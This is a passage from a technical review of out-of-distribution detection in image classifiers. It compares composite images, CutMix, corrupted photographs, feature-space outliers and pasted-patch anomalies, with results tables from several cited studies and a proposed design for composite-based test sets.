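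Tang and colleagues (2021) found that CODEs also improved detection in nearly every test with other scores. One of these, ODIN, divides the class scores by a large constant and slightly alters the image before computing confidence. With ODIN, CODEs raised the CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 79.50% to 83.48%, even though MMC on those images had not fallen. With Mahalanobis distance, they raised it from 59.94% to 64.74%. Adding CODEs to Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC over six OOD sets from 85.19% to 87.96% for a CIFAR-100 network and from 98.30% to 99.07% for a CIFAR-10 network.

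### Shuffled images and CutMix

Chen and colleagues measured detection directly. They tested TagFog's jigsaw images and its two extra losses (one based on text, one on shared labels) separately on CIFAR-100, with six OOD sets, and on 100 classes of ImageNet, with four:

| Training | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, ImageNet | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | 63.06 | 87.43 | 39.85 | 92.12 |
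| Jigsaw images only | 48.97 | 89.17 | 37.28 | 93.42 |
| Text loss only | 53.65 | 88.38 | 32.89 | 93.78 |
| Both extra losses, no jigsaw images | 48.62 | 89.82 | 32.35 | 93.87 |
| All three | 44.33 | 90.47 | 29.50 | 94.67 |

Jigsaw images alone cut FPR95 by 14 points on CIFAR-100 but by less than 3 on ImageNet, where the text loss helped much more. Adding jigsaw images to the other two losses cut FPR95 by a further 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3 on ImageNet.

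The smaller gain of 4 points may be the fairer estimate for CIFAR-100. The 14-point gain is measured from the first row of the table, which has the same values as a standard detector that Chen and colleagues list among existing methods. TagFog also trains with strong cropping, colour changes and conversion to grey. If the network in the first row was trained without these changes, some of the 14 points come from them.

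The averages combine very different results on individual OOD sets. For CIFAR-100, the complete method lowered FPR95 from 70.70% to 13.94% on cropped scenes from LSUN, but only from 70.85% to 66.74% on Textures. On Places365, another set of scenes, FPR95 rose from 71.85% to 76.00%.

Each of these jigsaw images comes from one photograph, so they provide little evidence about mixing classes. CutMix mixes photographs, usually of different classes, but also mixes their labels. Yun and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-100 network with it and used the network's confidence to detect seven kinds of OOD input, including other photographs and two types of noise. They report the percentage of OOD inputs rejected, which is 100% minus FPR95.

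| Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7 | 87.3 |
| CutMix | 31.0 | 94.4 |
| Cutout (a blank square) | 81.2 | 68.7 |
| Mixup (averaged photographs) | 88.2 | 49.3 |

CutMix more than halved the false acceptances. The network never trained on anything labelled as an outlier, and no training target spread probability equally over all the classes. Training on splices can therefore improve detection without the splices counting as OOD. It may be enough for the network to learn to recognise two partial objects and assign each only part of its confidence.

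Mixup also divides the label between two classes, but it reduced detection to chance, so the mixed label can't be the whole explanation, and the way the images are combined must matter too. But the main results average over photographs and noise, so they don't show how much of the gain came from each.

### Splices against ordinary corruptions

*A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) compared splices with another easily made kind of synthetic outlier. Its method pastes a rectangle from one photograph into a photograph of a different class, as CutMix does, then corrupts the result with noise, blur, fog, heavy compression or similar damage. The network has an extra class for these images and trains on one of them for every real photograph. At test time, the probability it assigns to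 the extra class is the detection score.

They also trained CIFAR-10 networks with other images in the extra class. The averages over six OOD sets, again converted to FPR95, include:

| Images in the extra class | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged photographs (mixup) | 39.4 | 90.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 28.5 | 93.2 |
| CutMix splices | 16.8 | 92.7 |
| Corrupted single photographs | 2.0 | 99.4 |
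| Splices, then corrupted | 1.6 | 99.5 |

Training on corrupted photographs accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding splices to them lowered FPR95 by 0.4 points, half of the 0.8-point standard deviation between training runs. Training on splices alone left eight times as many false acceptances as training on corrupted photographs.

Slightly foggy photographs made much better training outliers than splices of two classes, even though a foggy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. This weakens the argument that composites work because they show no class.

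Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found a similar result when they restricted the size of the pasted rectangle, which normally covers anywhere from 0% to 100% of the picture. Limiting it to between 10% and 90% raised FPR95 from 0.2% to 15.9%, and limiting it to between 40% and 60% raised it to 22.2%. The most useful images were therefore those in which one photograph filled almost the whole picture. These are close to ordinary corrupted photographs and usually still show their class. The researchers think they help because they lie just outside the trained classes and force the network to draw a tight boundary around those classes.

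Splicing did help in a test on CIFAR-100, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD set. FPR95 was 6.3% with splices alone, 3.3% with corruptions alone and 0.3% with both. Corrupting the photographs before splicing them, rather than after, raised it to 5.2%, which Hebbalaguppe and colleagues attribute to less varied outliers. The seams could also contribute, because splicing last leaves clean edges that the network can use as a shortcut, and no blur or noise is added afterwards to cover them.

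The very low error rates may partly reflect the choice of test sets. Five of the six consist of larger pictures cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which can leave traces that a network trained on blurred and compressed images might respond to. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs selected because classifiers confidently mistake them for known classes, the CIFAR-100 network wrongly accepted 55.8% of the images (measured as FPR95), compared with an average of 2.9% on the usual sets. The method still helped, since using an ordinary network's confidence scores resulted in an FPR95 of 83.7%.

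## What composites share with real unfamiliar inputs, and what they miss

A classifier can recognise the parts of an object without checking whether they form a whole. It may then mistake a wild cat of an unfamiliar species for a tabby because of its fur, and make the same mistake with a composite that has tabby fur in one corner. Training on composites penalises this mistake. But the wild cat's head, legs and tail are in the right places, so a classifier that has learned to reject badly assembled animals may still accept it.

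### Parts without a whole

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small patches, turns each one into a list of numbers, and adds a code for its position. From the first layer on, every patch can exchange information with every other. Several researchers had suggested that this helps the network to capture global structure. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, tested the idea by destroying the structure of single photographs in three ways:

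- Shuffling moves the pieces of the image to random positions.
- Rotation turns each piece by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, independently of the others.
- Infilling covers the centre of the image with pieces from its border.

A ViT classified 84.1% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When each 384-by-384-pixel photograph was cut into 144 pieces of 32 by 32 pixels and the pieces were shuffled within it, the model still classified 57.8% correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance.

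The network's patches are 16 pixels wide, so each 32-pixel piece holds exactly four of them. Shuffling these pieces leaves every patch intact and changes only the position codes. With 24-pixel pieces, seams ran through 56% of the network's patches, and accuracy fell to 32.9%. These pieces were also smaller, so the seams may not explain the whole drop. A comparable convolutional network reached 9.2% accuracy.

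In a 2 by 2 composite 224 pixels wide, the seams lie 112 pixels from the edge. That is exactly seven 16-pixel patches, so the seams fall between patches, and a ViT with this patch size could detect the splice only by comparing patches. With 32-pixel patches, the seams would run through some of them.

Qin and colleagues describe the altered images as largely unrecognisable to humans, but they support this with examples rather than a study of viewers. The claim is plausible when an image is shuffled in 144 pieces, but less so when the pieces are large, since people could name some of the rearranged silhouettes in experiments by Baker and colleagues.

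Convolutional networks can also classify many images using only small patches. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, designed a network that adds up evidence from patches of about 33 by 33 pixels, regardless of their position. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of images. Pei shows a milder form of this in an ordinary ResNet-50, which classifies separate pieces of a penguin photograph as "penguin" with more than 40% confidence.

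To test how useful such local evidence is, Qin and colleagues trained a ViT only on shuffled photographs with their original labels. It reached 79.1% accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs, about 5 points below the ordinary network. On ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as cartoons and other artwork, it scored 17 points below the ordinary network, losing close to half of that network's accuracy. Local features are therefore nearly sufficient for ordinary photographs but much less reliable when the style changes.

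They then trained networks to stop relying on these features. One of their losses is the suppression loss, applied to the altered images. Another pushes the network's output for the altered image away from its output for the original. With the equal-probability target, accuracy in percent changed as follows:

| Training | Altered images | ImageNet | Corrupted photographs | Artwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
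| Ordinary | None | 77.6 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
| | Rotated pieces | 78.2 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| Strong augmentation | None | 79.1 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| | Shuffled pieces | 79.3 | 56.2 | 23.4 |
| Strong augmentation and a larger training set | None | 84.4 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| | Shuffled pieces | 84.5 | 67.7 | 38.9 |

The gains were consistent but small, and smallest for the best network. They tended to grow with the severity of the corruption. A larger batch of ordinary photographs lowered accuracy, so the extra images per training step can't explain the improvement.

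The training also reduced the network's reliance on texture. On pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, the ordinary ViT predicted the texture class in 71.7% of the cases where it predicted either of the two. Training against rotated pieces lowered this to 66.5%.

None of the test images in these experiments had seams, so the networks must have learned something besides how to spot a seam. They may not have learned to check how parts are arranged, though. Training with the same target on noise or web photographs instead would show how much of the gain depends on the scrambling.

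These results concern accuracy on known classes, whereas composites are meant to help with images outside those classes. The results also come from 2021 networks trained on labelled photographs. Current vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, may differ in how much they rely on local parts.

### A new class is a whole object

Real unfamiliar objects are rarely jumbled. A new species of sparrow has a beak, wings and a tail where a bird should have them, and often the same feathers as its known relatives.

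Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, tested this kind of novelty on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50 on most of the classes (90 to 200) and held out 12 to 55 others for testing. They used pictures from the other three datasets as easier, unrelated outliers. They repeated this with three random choices of held-out classes.

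One method they compared was Outlier Exposure with web photographs. They removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds from the collection, so the training outliers contained no information about the test classes.

Their own method, MixOE, combines web photographs with photographs of known classes, either by averaging or by pasting a rectangle as in CutMix. The target is

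$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y_{in} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{U}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the known photograph, $y_{in}$ its label, and $\mathcal{U}$ equal probability for every class. If the known photograph makes up 70% of the picture and there are 200 classes, the correct class gets 0.7015 and each of the others 0.0015. The network should thus lose confidence gradually as the known object gives way to something else.

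The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the three choices of classes. The MixOE columns are for the cut-and-paste version.

| Dataset | Unrelated images, ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | MixOE | New classes, ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 28.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| Cars | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 31.1 |
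| Butterflies | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 59.8 |
| Birds | 31.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 |

Outlier Exposure nearly solved the easy problem on three of the four datasets, but slightly worsened performance on the hard problem on all four. MixOE improved performance on both problems, but an aircraft classifier trained with it still accepted seven out of ten pictures of unknown aircraft.

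To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's internal features in two dimensions. The web photographs surrounded the unrelated test images. Many images of new classes lay close to or among the known classes, where there were few web photographs. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but this one fits the detection results.

They also tried mixing only photographs of known classes, with CutMix or mixup labels. Of their tests, this is the closest to composites. It helped somewhat with new classes, though less than MixOE, and rarely helped with unrelated images. All of these test images were photographs, which makes it more likely that noise accounted for part of the larger gain Yun and colleagues measured with CutMix.

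Another of their experiments is relevant to whether CutMix labels and equal-probability targets work together. They trained on both mixtures of known photographs with mixed labels and web photographs with equal-probability targets. Accuracy fell by up to 10%. Compared with ordinary training, rejection of unrelated images was up to 10 points worse, and rejection of new classes was up to 20 points worse. They attribute this to some mixed images and web photographs having similar features but very different targets. A composite made from the same photographs as a CutMix image would be even more similar to it, so combining the two targets looks riskier than it does from the formulas alone.

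Nobody in this comparison trained on class-mixing composites with equal-probability targets, so the claim that such composites would fail on new aircraft or birds is a conjecture. The results for CODEs give it some support, since CODEs did not lower a CIFAR-100 network's confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs in either paper.

Some near-OOD tests may also count a reasonable answer as an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of showing a leopard to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a "cat" class. The classifier could reasonably reject the leopard or call it a cat. They chose datasets with narrow classes to avoid this ambiguity, because a classifier of individual bird species has no good label for a new species.

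### Seams as a shortcut

A network can also detect composites by their straight seams. Noroozi and Favaro dealt with a related shortcut in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016). Their network had to put nine shuffled tiles of a photograph back in order, which is easy if lines and colours continue from one tile to the next. To prevent this, they took each 64-pixel tile from a random position within its 75-pixel cell, which usually left a gap between neighbouring tiles.

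Blank gaps between the quarters would not be enough for composites. The puzzle network received only separate tiles, but a classifier trains on both composites and intact photographs. If only the composites had gaps, the classifier could identify them by the gaps even more easily than by the seams.

The bands would have to cover the same places in the ordinary photographs too. For a 2 by 2 grid on a CIFAR image, a vertical and a horizontal band, each two pixels wide, would hide the pixels next to the seams and cover about 12% of the image. Without an abrupt edge to rely on, the network would have to compare the content of the quarters, though it could still use differences in lighting or colour between them. This is a suggestion, and it might reduce accuracy somewhat on images this small.

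The evidence that seams matter in practice is indirect. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues got worse detection when splicing was the last step, but that could also be because the outliers were less varied.

If a network learned only the seams from scrambled images, larger pieces should work about as well as smaller ones, as long as the seams are visible. Qin and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet and two of their robustness tests differed by less than half a point across piece widths from 16 to 96 pixels. But the gains from scrambled images were only about a point, so this result is also consistent with size mattering a little. A direct test would compare composites with plain seams, composites with blended seams, and intact photographs with artificial lines.

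### Familiar material and limited variety

Every patch of a composite comes from a photograph of a known class, so a CIFAR-10 composite can contain fur, metal and water in new arrangements, but no giraffe pattern unless a training photograph happened to include one. Training on composites therefore doesn't expose the network to unfamiliar materials or parts. This may be why corrupted photographs, which at least have unfamiliar textures, were much better outliers than plain splices in the experiments by Hebbalaguppe and colleagues.

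Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, studied variety in collections of real outliers. Their theoretical argument is about which detectors training can rule out. Suppose three detectors all reject house numbers, but one accepts leaves and another accepts faces. Training on house numbers alone can't distinguish the three. Adding pictures of leaves rules out the detector that accepts them, so the worst remaining detector is no worse than before.

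The paper turns this into an upper bound on a detector's error. One term of the bound depends on the worst detector that still fits the training outliers, and that term can't grow when new kinds of image are added to the outlier collection. Reducing this upper bound doesn't guarantee fewer errors in practice. The argument also applies only when the larger collection includes everything in the smaller one. Neither composites nor web photographs include all of the other, so the argument can't be used to choose between them.

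Yao and colleagues used ImageNet pictures as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Performance stayed fairly stable when they reduced the collection to a tenth of its size but kept all 1,000 categories. Reducing the categories to 100 while keeping the collection at that smaller size made every method clearly worse. This partly agrees with what Hendrycks and colleagues had found for Outlier Exposure.

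The paper defines diversity by the number of semantic classes a collection covers, and composites are supposed to show none, so it is hard to say how diverse they are by this standard. Four-patch splices of ten classes allow 9,990 class arrangements and vastly more combinations of photographs, but counting arrangements would greatly overstate their variety if the network treats them all as pictures with a cross in the middle.

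The paper also proposes mixing outliers with each other to increase their variety. Its proof that this works assumes that a sufficiently even average of two images from different classes belongs to neither class. The argument for composites starts with a similar step, but for splicing instead of averaging. The proof also takes for granted that the mixture doesn't belong to any other class in the collection. This can fail for splices, since the top of a 9 on the bottom of a 6 can form an 8, and nothing in the proof rules out similar accidents for averages.

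The proposed method, diverseMix, averages two outliers and tends to give more weight to the one that the network still finds more like the training data. The average FPR95 over six OOD sets was:

| Treatment of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Averaging (mixup) | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| Cut and paste (CutMix), main results | 5.76 | 15.95 |
| Cut and paste (CutMix), appendix | 6.38 | 17.07 |
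| diverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

The paper gives two different sets of results for cut and paste, but neither shows a clear improvement over unmixed outliers. Averaging worked better than cut and paste, the opposite of what Yun and colleagues found for mixtures of known classes. Averaging may have worked better because it changes the local texture everywhere, while a spliced outlier still consists mostly of unaltered pieces of two outliers, which the network can reject separately.

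More variety did not help with every kind of unfamiliar image. With 200 ImageNet classes as known and the other 800 as outliers, diverseMix lowered FPR95 on far-OOD images from 54.95% with Outlier Exposure to 48.58%. On near-OOD images the two were about equal, at 59.81% and 59.12%.

Both did better on the near-OOD images than ordinary training, which scored 70.35%, whereas Outlier Exposure had failed to help with new aircraft and birds. The choice of outliers could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues removed every picture related to their test classes, while the 800 other ImageNet classes probably include close relatives of many known and unknown classes. If so, real outliers can help with new classes that resemble the known ones, but only when the collection contains something similar to those new classes, which composites of known classes can't supply.

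### Making outliers from pixels or from features

One can also generate outliers as lists of internal features, without making an image. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class and draws outliers from its low-probability outer region. These outliers have no seams or visual appearance because they are not images.

Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues compared the two approaches on medical images in *Know Your Space* (2023). They trained classifiers on ten datasets, including skin lesions, blood cells, kidney tissue and scans of organs. The OOD images were either of a different kind, such as a chest X-ray given to a skin classifier, or of the same kind but from a new class, such as an unfamiliar disease.

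They trained and tested with an energy score instead of softmax confidence. With the usual setting, the score of an image is

$$S = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$. Class scores of 5, 2 and 1 give $S = 5.07$, and scores of −5, −8 and −9 give −4.93. Softmax confidence is the same in both cases, but the energy score also reflects how weak the evidence is in the second. Training raises $S$ for images that the detector should accept and lowers it for outliers.

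The examples to accept, called inliers, can also be synthetic. They are either photographs mildly altered using a procedure called AugMix or feature lists drawn from the outer region of a class's bell curve. The paper's proposed method combines inliers made from features with outliers made from pixels. It makes each outlier by either strongly altering a photograph and shuffling it in a 4 by 4 grid, or passing the photograph through a large random filter.

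Averaged over the ten datasets, the AUROC in percent was:

| Outliers | Synthetic inliers | Different kind of image | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Generalized ODIN) | None | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| From features (VOS) | None | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| From features (VOS) | AugMix | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| From pixels, after Sinha and colleagues | None | 89.8 | 59.9 |
| From pixels, after Sinha and colleagues | AugMix | 82.3 | 70.7 |
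| From pixels, the proposed mix | From features | 98.5 | 86.5 |

Pixel outliers were better than feature outliers in both comparisons that used the same inliers. Without AugMix, however, they helped mainly with the easier problem of recognising different kinds of image. A detector trained on them did this fairly well, but it was only slightly better than chance at recognising new diseases and cell types, and worse than the method with no outliers. The tests on aircraft and birds showed the same pattern.

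Even for different kinds of image, the averages include large failures. The detector trained on kidney tissue with pixel outliers had an AUROC of 100% for blood cells but 13.7% for retinal scans, so it usually rated the scans as more ordinary than kidney tissue.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues conclude that pixel outliers are consistently better than feature outliers, but on skin lesions the advantage depends on the inliers. With inliers made from pixels, their skin lesion test gives an AUROC of 77.3% for pixel outliers and 61.5% for feature outliers. These figures match the main results for the versions without AugMix, averaged over the five sets with a different kind of image and the three with new classes. For the versions with AugMix, the same average is 77.9% for pixel outliers and 77.1% for feature outliers.

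The proposed combination reached 91.8% on skin lesions. It also seems to use different pixel outliers from the version that reached 77.3%, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the inliers. The pixel outliers in all these experiments are far more varied than a plain splice, and each jigsaw among them is made from a single photograph. The experiments therefore support making outliers from pixels, but provide little evidence about mixing classes.

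### Outliers aimed at particular gaps

Some methods leave the scene intact and alter only the object. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) addresses misleading backgrounds. If nearly all waterbirds in the training set are on water, a classifier may learn to recognise the water and then confidently call a boat a waterbird. Random composites are poorly suited to this problem because they cut up the background along with the bird.

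Regmi's method, ASCOOD, estimates which pixels matter most for the correct class. It computes how much the class score $z_c$ would change with each pixel,

$$G = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

and sets the smallest values of $G$ to zero, which leaves mainly the pixels on the bird. The outlier is then $x' = x + \alpha G$. With a large enough $\alpha$, the bird is no longer recognisable, but the water around it looks nearly the same. The network trains on the result with an equal-probability target. A simpler version shuffles the important pixels among themselves.

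Adding a little of $G$ raises the network's score for the correct class, even though it damages the image of the bird. The outliers can therefore be hard, like the hardened CODEs. But the method locates the bird using the same network it is training. Early in training, the network hasn't learned to do this, so the supposed outlier may still clearly show a waterbird. Regmi therefore limits the size of the network's features, to reduce overconfidence and keep the outlier loss from dominating the classification loss.

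Pei's method uses background regions of unaltered images as OOD examples, so the examples have no artificial seams. On ImageNet, it lowered FPR95 for the plants and animals of iNaturalist to 14.80%, from 54.99% with an ordinary ResNet-50's softmax confidence. Training on these regions also directly discourages the network from recognising a class by its background. However, they can't contain materials missing from the training photographs, and many contain no object.

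The table compares these outliers by what they can teach a network. The entries follow from how each method works and not from measurements.

| Outliers | Whole objects from new classes | Unfamiliar textures | Straight seams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composites of known classes | No | No | Yes |
| Background regions (Pei) | Sometimes, in the background | No | No |
| Altered object pixels (Regmi) | No | Distorted ones | No |
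| Altered and shuffled photographs (Narayanaswamy and colleagues) | No | Distorted ones | Yes |
| Web photographs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web photographs pasted into known ones (Zhang and colleagues) | Sometimes, or parts of them | Yes | Yes |

Of these, only web photographs regularly supply whole new objects. A diffusion model could in principle generate such objects on request, including close relatives of the known classes. But someone would still have to choose the objects and check that the results don't belong to a known class, which is part of the work that composites avoid.

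### When a pasted patch resembles the real fault

Pasted patches are much closer to the real problem in inspection and medical scans. A scratched screw or a scan with a small lesion is normal almost everywhere, and the detector has to find the one region that isn't.

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Outliers with Foreign Patch Interpolation*, train a network on such regions. They take the same patch from two normal scans and blend the second into the first:

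$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x_A + \alpha\,x_B$$

The network has to estimate $\alpha$ at every pixel, where zero means the pixel is unaltered. A small $\alpha$ makes the patch faint, so the network also learns to detect subtle changes.

*CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) uses sharp patches. The method cuts a rectangle from a photograph of a flawless product, pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph, and trains a network to tell the result from the original. On MVTec, a dataset of industrial products and surfaces with real defects, it reached an AUROC of 96.6% when it started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

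A pasted rectangle can help train a network to detect scratches without looking exactly like one, because the network only needs to become sensitive to local irregularities, and real damage often has abrupt edges too. But a network that learns to rely on obvious seams can miss subtle defects. *Natural Synthetic Anomalies for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) therefore blends the patches smoothly into their surroundings, and reached 97.2% on MVTec without using any other dataset. It differs from the unblended method in several other ways, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of blending.

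A damaged screw is still a screw, so these outliers can keep their class. They count as abnormal because flawless products almost never look like that. Pasting suits this task because the training examples it creates differ from normal images in a similar way to real faults. A composite doesn't resemble a new species of bird in this way.

### Composites as a test set

Composites are as easy to make for testing as for training, but a good result on them can be very misleading. Qin and colleagues report that all three of their training losses lowered accuracy on scrambled images to near chance. An ordinary ViT can score 57.8% on such images, so the drop would look like a large improvement to anyone using them as the test set. The same kind of training added only about a point on real changes of style and image quality.

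Changing the grid or the source photographs between training and testing would not solve this, because a network that detects seams could still pass the test. Even a network that checks whether parts fit together might accept every unknown aircraft, despite passing the test.

Composites can still be useful for finding out what a network has learned, if the test also includes images that separate the possible clues. For a 2 by 2 grid, one could use four sets:

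| | No visible seams | Visible seams |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters from one photograph | Intact photographs | Intact photographs with thin lines along the grid |
| Quarters from different classes | Composites with blended seams | Raw composites |

If a network relies on seams to detect composites, it will lose confidence on intact photographs with added lines and stay confident on blended composites. The reverse will happen if it relies on how the image's parts are arranged. Blending alters the pixels near the seams, so the intact photographs should get the same smoothing in the same places.

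Neither result predicts how the network will handle a new class. Testing that requires whole photographs of classes held out from training, including some classes closely related to the known ones. Scores for unrelated images should be reported separately, because the aircraft classifier with Outlier Exposure accepted 1.2% of those images but 79.9% of the unknown aircraft.
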